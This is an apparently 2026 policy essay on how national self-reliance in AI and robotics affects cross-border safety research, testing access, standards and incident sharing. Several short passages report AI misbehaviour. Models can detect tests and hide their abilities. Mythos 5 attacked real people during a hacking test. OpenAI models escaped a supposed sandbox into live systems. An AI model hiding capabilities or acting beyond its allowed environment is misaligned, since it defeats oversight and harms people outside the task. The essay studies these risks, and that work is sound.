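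Washington then changed course. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

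The interruption lasted about six weeks and affected only some models, so probably little research was lost. A longer one would matter more, because the American government has less capacity to do the same work. British government funding for AISI is about $480 million, according to The Star. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. Even spread over ten years, the British money would be nearly five times as much a year. CAISI has announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But if every new model must go through CAISI first, AISI may not get access until after the public does.

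Britain lost access because it had no frontier model of its own and the country that had one withheld it, not because Britain tried to become self-reliant. A British model would give AISI something to test that no foreign government could withhold, though it would not help the institute examine the American models that British people use. Self-reliance could still reduce access in the way critics describe, because American developers would have less reason to open their models to British testers if Britain excluded those models from its market.

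Open-weight models soften the loss of access because anyone can study them without the developer's permission, including with the safeguards removed. On hacking tasks, AISI found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the range across all abilities at three to twelve months. A researcher whom Washington had cut off completely could therefore still study abilities that frontier models had reached within the past year. That is good enough for much work on misuse, but it is a poor substitute when a problem appears first in the strongest models. One such problem, which Bengio and colleagues describe, is that some models can now tell when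 they are being tested and may hide what they can do.

China's pursuit of independence in AI has given foreign safety researchers more to examine, because its leading developers publish their models' weights. Publishing weights also creates a safety problem, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it.

### Computing power and money

A national AI programme could take money and computers away from safety work. Woodward and Rogoyski expect one frontier model to cost $1–3 billion, which is two to six times all of AISI's government funding. A middle power training its own would face pressure to take money from anything that did not help the model compete.

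Testers are already short of computing power. The French government's evaluation institute has published advice on what testers should do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. International guidance for testers, published in July 2026, leaves open whether less resource-intensive versions of a test count as good practice. AISI has released a tool that stops a test run once the estimate is precise enough.

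But much of what governments buy for self-reliance is useful to safety researchers too. A publicly owned computing centre that can run an open-weight model for a health service can also run it for a university team studying the model's flaws. The effect therefore depends on what the programme buys. Public computers that researchers can use add to safety work, while a race to train a national champion probably takes away from it. The cost comparison shows only what a government could crowd out, not whether any government has done so.

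### Researchers who work across borders

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, American researchers' foreign co-authors have most often come from China since 2017, when it overtook Britain.

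Years of worsening relations did not end joint work, but these data cannot show whether self-reliance is ending it now. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series stops at about the time the United States began its broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022. The series also counts papers, which lag researchers' decisions to start or avoid a project by a year or more.

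Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so a complete break with China would directly stop only a minority of them. The loss could be larger in China, where fewer people work on the subject. Both sides would also lose what they learn informally from each other.

Formal rules already discourage some joint projects. Universities typically ask academics to assess whether others could misuse their results, check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and consult the list of export-controlled goods and knowledge. A large laboratory has staff for this, but two doctoral students do not. As governments treat more of AI as strategic, more projects will need these checks.

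Counts of international joint papers can also rise because researchers return to their home countries. A paper by two Chinese-born scientists in California counts as purely American. If one of them returns to Beijing and they keep working together, their next paper counts as international.

International exchanges have spread knowledge about AI capabilities at least as readily as knowledge about safety. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues write that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry. A government that wants to slow a rival therefore has a reason to restrict such exchanges.

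Some of the same people later built links on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, who once ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and Andrew Yao, who left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004, both sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Two careers are weak evidence of the general effect of migration, but they suggest that if governments restrict movement now, the harm to safety work may appear only after a decade or more, when a generation of senior scientists has no personal ties abroad.

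### Joint tests of a Chinese model

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of joint British and American safety work. It found that Kimi K3 was well behind closed American models at hacking. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment appeared on 23 July, so people who defend computer systems had a few days' warning of what the model could do before its weights were due.

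The testers used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that scores how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. They also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through from start to finish. Every model had the same limit on how much text it could process.

In both trials, Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. It scored 32% on the benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It also completed an average of 17 of the network's 32 steps, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

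These results are fairly reliable as a ranking but less reliable as a forecast of real harm. Moonshot's hosting of the model allowed only some of the tests, so its overall rating rests on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built through it.

The joint work means that ministries in London and Washington can now compare a Chinese model with American ones on the same tests, without relying on developers' claims. The study required foreign access to the model but no help from Beijing. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 inside China in the name of self-reliance, neither government could have measured it.

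Two months later, the US government asked American companies to withhold their models from the same British partner. Allies seem to find it easier to jointly examine a rival's model than one of their own.

### The network of safety institutes

The wider forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

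The network's new name drops the word "safety", and its work now concentrates on the science of measurement. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. Most governments promote their own interests in international bodies, but few say so when announcing technical work.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document covers tests graded by software, often by another AI model. It advises independent testers to first state exactly which ability they mean to measure, then check that the test measures it. It also advises them to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones and look for signs that a model saw the questions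 in training.

The most useful advice for comparing models is to score every model's answers in the same way but allow the wording of the questions to differ, because wording that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, each model should get the wording that works best for it. Without such a rule, a British and a Japanese team could report different abilities for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

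The document is narrow for twenty months of work. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), tests of how often a model misbehaves, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. Members plan to cover agents next.

The Seoul meeting came less than two weeks after the United States lifted its June restrictions. The head of South Korea's institute said delegates were uneasy and asked Washington for earlier information before any similar step (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). They still finished the document. In this case cooperation on methods continued despite a dispute over access, probably because sharing methods reveals much less than sharing models.

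A second forum is taking shape around China. On 17 July President Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which observers see as a rival to American-led efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). If the two forums adopt different test methods, a country that uses both Chinese and American models may be unable to compare their safety results.

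### Reports of incidents

Safety researchers learn much from failures. If each government collects reports only from its own developers and keeps them secret, researchers elsewhere may repeat the same failures. Information already crosses borders slowly. Australian officials disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

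A British case shows how AI safety research can depend on a foreign model and, once published, help developers in other countries. During an AISI hacking test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that re-created the situation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so developers in several countries can use the result. AISI could do this work only because Anthropic, an American company, had given it the model.

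Governments have not yet agreed on who should receive incident reports. The Trump administration's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A few days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international registry of serious incidents that would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). National bodies could feed the reports they receive into such a registry. Countries would first need a common definition of an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest is a suitable subject for cooperation even between rivals.

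### What rivals can share without giving away capability

Countries that do not trust each other have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

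Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research have the same property. They look for four dangers: the work could advance the most capable systems everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. The table gives their view of four areas and the most relevant danger in each.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Their judgement |
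|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about an AI system | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Better suited to rivals |
| Protocols and good practice | A common definition of an AI incident | A state steers the standard to favour its own firms | Better suited to rivals |
| Shared infrastructure | Software for running safety experiments | The same tools speed up work on capability | Harder |
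| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model | Tests for weapons-related abilities draw on secret knowledge | Harder |

Verification does best because a partner only has to confirm something both sides already know. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way, letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some cases are still difficult. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how the owner protects the site.

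Protocols do well because they mostly consist of existing knowledge. Their weakness is that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who nonetheless think the most influential standards bodies work well.

By this reasoning, allies should be able to share more than rivals. The Kimi K3 study is consistent with this, because it was a joint evaluation, one of the harder kinds of cooperation. But Washington's request in September shows that even close allies treat evaluations of their best models as sensitive.

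*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a similar view. It came out of a conference in Singapore where scientists from many countries met to agree on what to study. The report compares safety research with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information and standards. The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI is listed.

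They recommend treating safer open-weight models as a shared interest, since a dangerous model that one country releases soon reaches all the others. They want developers to test what an open model could do after someone retrains it to cause harm, and to filter dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard they consider the hardest to remove afterwards. These methods make a model safer without making it much more capable, so a developer loses little by sharing them.

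The aviation comparison is only partly convincing because AI developers face weaker penalties for accidents than aircraft manufacturers do. When an aircraft crashes, airlines stop buying it and regulators ground it, so both manufacturers gain from fewer accidents. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and say that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If that is right, wider adoption of known methods would help more than many joint research projects.

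### The case that separation does little harm

Defenders of national control argue that some safety knowledge is dangerous in itself. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is also a guide to the hard parts of making one. Canada's safety institute favours openness about the purpose and method of tests, but would withhold both data on weapons and hacking and details of how to get round safeguards. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because developers may train on them. Trusted institutes can still cooperate under such secrecy by exchanging material that they do not publish.

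The American request in September is a harder case. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold. A government that learns of these flaws first has good reason to repair its own systems before telling others. But British hospitals run much of the same software, and a delay leaves them exposed longer.

Wider access also adds risk. The July incident at AISI happened during a safety test, and every additional tester is another place where a test can get out of control. Developers' own tests carry the same risk. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that, in the same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment. Better containment would make testing safer, whoever runs it.

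Separation can even improve research if independent teams check one another. If two teams each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same test, and half of each team's misses come from a flaw in that test, both miss it about 11% of the time. If one team has no access to the model, the chance of missing the ability goes back to 20%. Teams therefore do best when they use different methods on the same model, which requires them to share models but to share tests less than the network's members are working towards.

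This is a reason to have several national institutes, and it means countries with their own developers can make an extra contribution. A Chinese team that tests Chinese models in its own way may find problems that British and American teams miss, though other countries benefit only if the team publishes its findings.

The most ambitious counter-argument is that a policy that slows both safety and capability work can still help if it slows capability more, because what matters for safety is how much safety work has been done relative to capability. Chip controls might do this, since training larger models needs enormous computing power, while writing standards or filtering data needs much less. But a laboratory that loses chips may cut its safety work first. For example, a laboratory might use 1,000 units of computing power, 50 of them for safety, and then lose 400. If it keeps the 50 units,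 safety work rises from about 5% of capability work to 9%. If it cuts safety to 10 units to keep up with competitors, the figure falls to less than 2%.

Safety methods from abroad matter too, because a developer who is a year behind can use what others learned in that year. Suppose a laboratory can add 12 useful methods a year, 10 from foreign researchers and two of its own, and would reach some dangerous ability in one year, with 12 methods available. If chip controls delay that by a year and research still flows freely, it would have 24. But if the same rivalry blocks four-fifths of the foreign methods in both years, it would have only eight. On these numbers, the delay leaves the laboratory with more methods only if more than 40% of the foreign ones still get through.

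None of this evidence isolates the effect of self-reliance on safety research. Bucknall and colleagues assess which kinds of cooperation are risky, the Singapore Consensus sets priorities, and the Kimi K3 study measures one model. A proper test would compare how safety work changed after a country adopted a self-reliance policy with how it changed over the same period in a similar country that did not. It would also have to separate the policy's effect from that of the export controls that usually come with it. American chip controls, China's drive for its own chips and the field's rapid growth all happened within a few years, so even good figures on papers or budgets would be hard to interpret.

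The closest evidence on relative speed gives little support to the idea that controls have gained time. The gap between Chinese open models and closed models on hacking tasks narrowed between 2025 and 2026, while the controls were in force, though it might have narrowed faster without them. Kimi K3 was more capable at release than any earlier open model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot did not need a research breakthrough to add stronger safeguards, since closed-model developers already had them. But it would also have needed safeguards that keep working after anyone alters the model's weights, and Bengio and colleagues say researchers everywhere still have work to do on those.

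## Robot safety across divided markets

Safety research on robots depends partly on trade in the machines. Researchers who lose access to a foreign AI model can often study an open-weight one instead, but studying a robot requires the physical machine. Rules that favour domestic robots could therefore slow this research more directly than a national AI programme would. Robots can also hurt people in ways that software alone cannot, for example by falling on them.

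### What robot safety work consists of

Most industrial robots work behind fences. Where people share the space, engineers either limit how hard the robot can press or strike a person, or make it stop before it touches anyone. To stop in time, it has to start reacting at a distance of at least

distance = walking speed × time to stop + distance the robot covers while stopping

Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre a second needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and 0.3 seconds to brake. It travels about 0.35 metres before stopping, while someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres. The robot must start reacting when the person is at least 1.15 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors.

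This calculation assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid's motors must keep correcting its balance, so it falls if they lose power. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about as much energy as a 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from nearly five metres. An emergency stop can therefore be dangerous, and designers need a way for the robot to sit or kneel first.

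Cybersecurity matters because an intruder who controls the robot may be able to override these protections. The AI that steers the robot needs separate trials, because engineers cannot check a neural network by reading it line by line. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without an accident, testers can be 95% confident that its accident rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 accident-free trials, and a major software update may mean starting again.

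Trials with trained staff also miss some of the dangers. Prather (2025) argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards were written for static machines and overlook untrained users and the emotional influence of humanoid robots.

### How countries write the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a robotics committee with 33 participating countries, including China and the United States, and 10 observers. Sweden's standards institute runs the committee's secretariat. The committee has published 34 standards and is working on 23 more. Its work does not cover toys or military robots.

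Companies take part in ISO's standards work through national bodies. When ISO proposed a safety standard for balancing robots, the British trade association MTA invited comments in *ISO/NP 25785-1* (2025) for a national committee to consider before deciding Britain's response. Engineers then argue over the wording in working groups. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a robot parts maker that is itself involved, describes meetings lasting several days, with smaller groups working on unresolved questions in between.

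Each country has one vote. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If only the 33 participating members voted, nine could block a draft, but neither China nor the United States could block one alone. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a government that loses a vote can still write its own standard.

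| Type of robot | Main standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, mainly fixed arms | ISO 10218 | New edition in 2025 |
| Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| Personal care robots, including those in homes | ISO 13482 | Published |

The standard for industrial robots is the most mature. Its 2025 edition includes the force and pressure limits from an earlier ISO document, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*. The website also gives 2027 as a rough estimate for when the standard for balancing robots will appear.

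The ISO draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need power to stay upright. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by a human operator. A planned second part will cover fitting robots into particular jobs. The draft applies only where the public is kept out or has restricted access. Chinese humanoids in the United States are used almost solely for entertainment and research, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. A humanoid dancing for a crowd would therefore fall outside the draft, even though it may be closer to untrained people than a factory robot is. Until standards exist, companies that use humanoids bear the risk of injuries from falls, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* (2025).

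### Whether the rules are diverging

Europe is working from the same text as ISO. The German standards body DIN lists a European version of the balancing-robot standard, begun in January 2026. If European countries adopt it, they will have to withdraw conflicting national standards.

Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* calls China the only country with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids, HEIS 2026. It says North American practice certifies the workspace while the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, so the approval processes are separate. If that is right, a manufacturer whose robot passed the Chinese tests would still have to show an American customer that the robot is safe in a particular warehouse.

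The trade site Robot Today probably draws too sharp a contrast between the two approaches. ISO plans to cover both the robot and its use, so the approaches could become stages of one process. Robot Today also reports that all the frameworks now treat cybersecurity as part of physical safety. According to The Robot Report, a study group at IEEE, an engineering association that works with the ISO committee, has proposed shared tests of stability and of how robots respond to a fall.

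Some of China's new standards have little to do with safety. Two that take effect in April 2027 define terms and set quality requirements and tests for harmonic drives, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). They help Chinese gear makers prove the quality of their products, and foreign customers could use the standards too.

So far the main difference is timing. But Chinese firms ship nearly all the world's humanoids, and they may resist redesigning them for an international standard that arrives later. The July 2026 American rule on foreign robots adds a different kind of barrier, because it depends on where a robot and its parts come from and does not limit how hard the robot can hit someone.

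### Access to cheap Chinese robots

American robotics laboratories depend heavily on Unitree. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the US ban, says Unitree makes the only commercially available humanoids with an open development platform, which lets buyers write their own software. Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia bought its robots through the distributor RoboStore, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Researchers have even used Unitree humanoids for experimental surgery, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

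Prominent robotics researchers criticized the July rule. Some researchers and start-ups told Business Insider that the rule shut them out of affordable hardware, according to a Global Times opinion piece, which had an obvious interest in the complaint. Georg Stieler, the robotics consultant who pointed to the failure of American drone policy, told Demaitre that the rule could cut researchers off from future low-cost Chinese machines "before comparable Western alternatives exist".

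Companies are more divided. MassRobotics, a Boston robotics centre, surveyed 14 of them in August. Six (43%) called the rule beneficial, six called it detrimental, and two expected no effect (Demaitre, 2026, *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions*). Those already manufacturing in the United States tended to like it. The survey was small and covered business, so it provides little evidence about safety research.

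The immediate loss is small because the FCC had already authorised the Unitree G1, the humanoid laboratories use most, so they can still buy it. That access may not last. Adam Chan, the FCC's national security counsel, said in ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026) that the agency's listings generally affect only new models, but that it recently gave itself the power to ban certain authorised ones too.

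An exception for new models lets importers bring in up to 4,000 robots of each model for testing, evaluation and product development. The FCC wants to cut that limit to 40. Importers can ask for written approval to bring in more. The Foundation for American Innovation calls researchers' fears unfounded and thinks the 4,000 limit is far too high.

Forty robots would be enough for most laboratories. If each ran 100 trials a day, they would complete the 300,000 trials in the earlier example in 75 days. The conditions attached to the exception may matter more than the number:

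- The importer cannot market or sell the robots, according to Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*. A university could therefore presumably no longer order a new model from a distributor's stock, and would have to arrange the import itself.
- Chan's examples are companies developing products. The Foundation for American Innovation reads the exception as covering research institutions too, but a professor who wants to publish a study of how humanoids fall has no product to develop. The FCC could settle this by naming safety research as a permitted purpose.

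So far, the harm to safety research is mostly a forecast. It will be easier to judge when Unitree releases a successor to the G1 and American laboratories try to get it.

### A security flaw in Unitree's robots

In March 2025, security researchers reported that Unitree robots came with an undocumented remote-access service. It was on by default and silently connected each robot to the company's servers, according to California Insider's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Call for Federal Investigations Into Chinese Robotics Company*. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) credits two researchers with finding the apparent backdoor.

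The warning soon became a political matter. In May, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described Unitree's ties to the Chinese government and the company's sales to universities known for weapons research, and called for federal investigations. The federal government later cited the backdoor in its case for the July 2026 ban.

Fixing a flaw in a robot's software depends more on the manufacturer than warning users about it does. An American laboratory can disconnect its robot from the internet, but it normally needs the company that controls the software to fix the flaw. The FCC's waiver for software updates allows manufacturers to make such repairs but does not require them to.

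Owners may not hear about a security flaw from the manufacturer. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) reports a US finding that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about such flaws. If so, foreign owners depend on independent researchers who can obtain the robots and take them apart, as happened with Unitree.

Eagle Electronics, an American maker of communication modules, argued in comments to the FCC that foreign design alone should not count in deciding who produced a device if an American company has sole control over software updates and arranges an independent security evaluation. A similar test for robots would address hacking more directly than the July rule, because it would depend on who can change the machine after it is sold, but it would not address a cut-off of parts.

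### Whether the ban reduces the risk

The ban should reduce the risk of large numbers of insecure foreign robots entering American homes and factories over the next decade. It does less about today's machines, which stay on sale, and American robots can have security flaws too.

Some of the risk will move to other countries. Rueben Scriven of Interact Analysis told Demaitre that Chinese humanoid makers were already focusing their overseas expansion on the Asia-Pacific region. Insecure models will still reach customers there, while American researchers may have fewer of them to examine. An allied country such as Japan could then have these robots in use with less research available to expose their flaws.

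The ban may also hide risk. The Verge found new companies selling barely disguised DJI drones in the United States after the earlier drone ban, according to SoylentNews. The FCC describes a similar problem with Eken doorbell cameras, whose flaws let hackers watch private video. Twelve days after an FCC commissioner publicly raised the matter in 2024, another company obtained new approvals for electrically identical cameras with an application signed by Eken employees.

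When a flaw turns up in one model, the FCC has no quick way to find identical models sold under other names. A disguised robot could be more dangerous than one sold openly, because its owner would not know that a warning about the flaw applied to it.

The FCC has proposed requiring manufacturers to list each device's hardware and software components, including who produced them and where. It estimates the cost at up to $10,000 for each hardware product and less than $5,000 for each existing software program. Those sums are small for a company that sells thousands of robots, but less so for a start-up. The lists would help safety researchers only if the FCC let them search the data, or searched it for them when they reported a flaw.

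### Accident reports

In the United States, employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions from workplace accidents to safety regulators, and the federal regulator publishes data on severe injuries. EU countries exchange warnings about dangerous consumer products through Safety Gate, a public system. Neither system was designed for robots. A report that a machine crushed someone's hand may not include which software was running, and a humanoid robot that falls beside a worker without touching anyone may never appear in the data.

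Accidents at public events can be even harder to track. In *US Lawmakers Move to Ban Chinese Robots from Federal Use*, Clarke mentions a humanoid that struck a child during a dance performance. A news story can alert the public, but engineers elsewhere need to know whether the operator, the balance software or a failed joint caused the accident.

Sharing reports across borders matters most for rare faults. Suppose a fault in one model injures someone once a year for every 10,000 robots in use. A country with 2,000 of them would expect one injury in five years and could dismiss it as bad luck. Ten such countries that pooled their reports would see about two a year and could notice the common cause. China installs most of the world's industrial robots, so many faults probably appear in its factories first. In October, scientists proposed an international registry of AI incidents. It could include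 robots, but it would miss much of the evidence if China stayed out.

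## The conditions under which allied cooperation holds

Allied cooperation is vulnerable because each government can gain by not cooperating while the others continue to. A country benefits most from an international registry of robot accidents if it keeps its own accidents quiet while every other country reports theirs. A government can also make access to its market depend on local factories, as the United States does with foreign robot makers, while its own firms go on selling to allies. It can let its firms take over customers that an ally's firms have given up, or read an ally's test results while withholding its own AI models. If every government does this, they all end up worse off than if none had.

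### When keeping a promise pays

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why governments with common interests still fail to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma between allies, each government gets *T* each year if it alone withdraws, *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both withdraw and *S* if it alone keeps cooperating, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In a single round, withdrawing is better whatever the partner does, so both withdraw and get *P*, although both would have preferred *R*.

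Allies deal with each other year after year, so a government also has to think about what happens afterwards. Suppose that it withdraws and gets *T* once, and that its partner then withdraws too, leaving both with *P* for good. Let *d* be the weight the government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the arrangement collapses anyway, for example after an election, which also leaves both sides with *P*. Cooperating is at least as good as withdrawing if

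*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The left side is the weight the government gives to next year after allowing for the chance that the arrangement will have ended by then. The right side rises with the immediate gain from withdrawing, *T* − *R*, and falls with the loss from a breakdown, *R* − *P*.

With *T* = 10, *R* = 6, *P* = 3 and *d* = 0.9, the right side is 4/7, or about 0.57. Cooperation then survives only if *q* is below about 36%. The gain from withdrawing is always 4, but the later losses that have to outweigh it shrink quickly as a collapse becomes more likely:

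| Yearly chance of collapse | Later losses from withdrawing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | Cooperate |
| 10% | 12.8 | Cooperate |
| 20% | 7.7 | Cooperate |
| 30% | 5.1 | Cooperate |
| 40% | 3.5 | Withdraw |

A limit of 36% allows for an arrangement so risky that it would last less than three years on average, but the calculation assumes that the partner notices a withdrawal within a year. If a government can cheat for two years before anyone finds out, the limit falls to about 16%, and if it can cheat for three years, to about 8%.

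Self-reliance makes a country safer from its allies but also more likely to end cooperation itself. A country that can make its own magnets loses less when cooperation ends. If that raises its *P* from 3 to 4, the collapse risk it will tolerate falls from 36% to about 26%. Its partner also has less to gain from threatening a cut-off. If that lowers the partner's *T* from 10 to 8, the collapse risk the partner will tolerate rises to about 56%.

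The model's payoffs are invented, and real alliances have more than two members, which differ greatly in size. The model is useful for working out whether a change makes cooperation easier or harder to sustain, but it cannot predict when a particular alliance will break.

### What institutions add

Keohane thinks international institutions work mainly by supplying information and making agreements easier to reach, rather than by enforcing them as courts would, because governments rarely sign away the right to break an agreement. He borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers less than a good one is worth, so owners of good cars keep them and some useful sales never happen. Governments likewise turn down useful agreements when they cannot tell whether a partner will keep its word. A government that leaks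 and argues in public can therefore be easier to make a deal with than a secretive one, because its partners can judge how firmly it supports the deal.

Institutions also link issues, so a government tempted to protect its makers of nuts and bolts may hold back if breaking the trade rules would close foreign markets to its semiconductors. A reputation for breaking promises also makes future agreements harder to reach. Keohane has less confidence in formal punishment. By the early 1980s, members of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without success.

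For chips, robots and AI models, this reasoning suggests six conditions that would make cooperation more durable:

| Condition | Effect in the model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about what partners do | Shortens the time in which a partner can cheat unnoticed | Members report every sale of a controlled machine |
| Published criteria | Lowers *q*, because partners can tell a general rule from a reprisal | A stated level of performance above which a chip needs a licence |
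| Notice and appeal | Lowers *q*, because there is time to settle a dispute | Thirty days' warning before a government suspends an AI model abroad |
| Verification of origin | Lowers *T*, because a country cannot profit by relabelling a rival's goods | Audits of where a robot's magnets come from |
| Compensation for losers | Raises *R* for the country that gives up most | Payments for lost sales or servicing contracts |
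| Laws that outlast a government | Lowers the part of *q* that comes from elections | A supply guarantee that only the legislature can cancel |

Foreign users of Anthropic's models got no notice before the June 2026 directive cut them off and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy.

Governments will sometimes accept fairly demanding terms for cooperation. After the 1973 oil crisis, Western oil importers set up the International Energy Agency and agreed to share oil in an emergency with whichever members were shortest of it, under a formula fixed in advance. Keohane notes that members could guess who would give and who would receive, but not how much. A shared stock of germanium or magnets could work the same way, and would be easier to agree on before a shortage than during one.

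Keohane's critics say he leaves out rivalry among partners. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that governments also care whether a partner gains more than they do, because that partner may later become a competitor. The model can include this concern. If a government that withdraws alone gets 10 while its partner gets 1, and it counts half of its nine-point lead as a further benefit, its *T* rises to 14.5 and the collapse risk it will tolerate falls from 36% to 18%. Allies whose firms compete for the same customers, as American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers do, may therefore need better safeguards than allies whose industries hardly overlap.

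### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The longest test of allied export controls was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies limited sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and China. It began work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. It had no treaty and perhaps no written agreement, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members kept common lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods. Their representatives met weekly in Paris to consider requests for exceptions, and every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could object to another's sale.

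In about 30 years, governments invoked a national interest only about a dozen times to go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused. This low number makes the members look more disciplined than they were, because governments settled many awkward cases privately or never submitted them.

The United States caused much of the strain. It was the strictest member, objecting to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom turned down in 1977, yet by then it was making about half of all requests itself, mostly for computers. It also regularly missed the 18-day deadline for decisions. French and German officials suspected that it was holding up their sales to help American firms, although the Office of Technology Assessment found the slow American review process a more likely cause. The partners could not tell a delay from a defection, which is what matters in the model.

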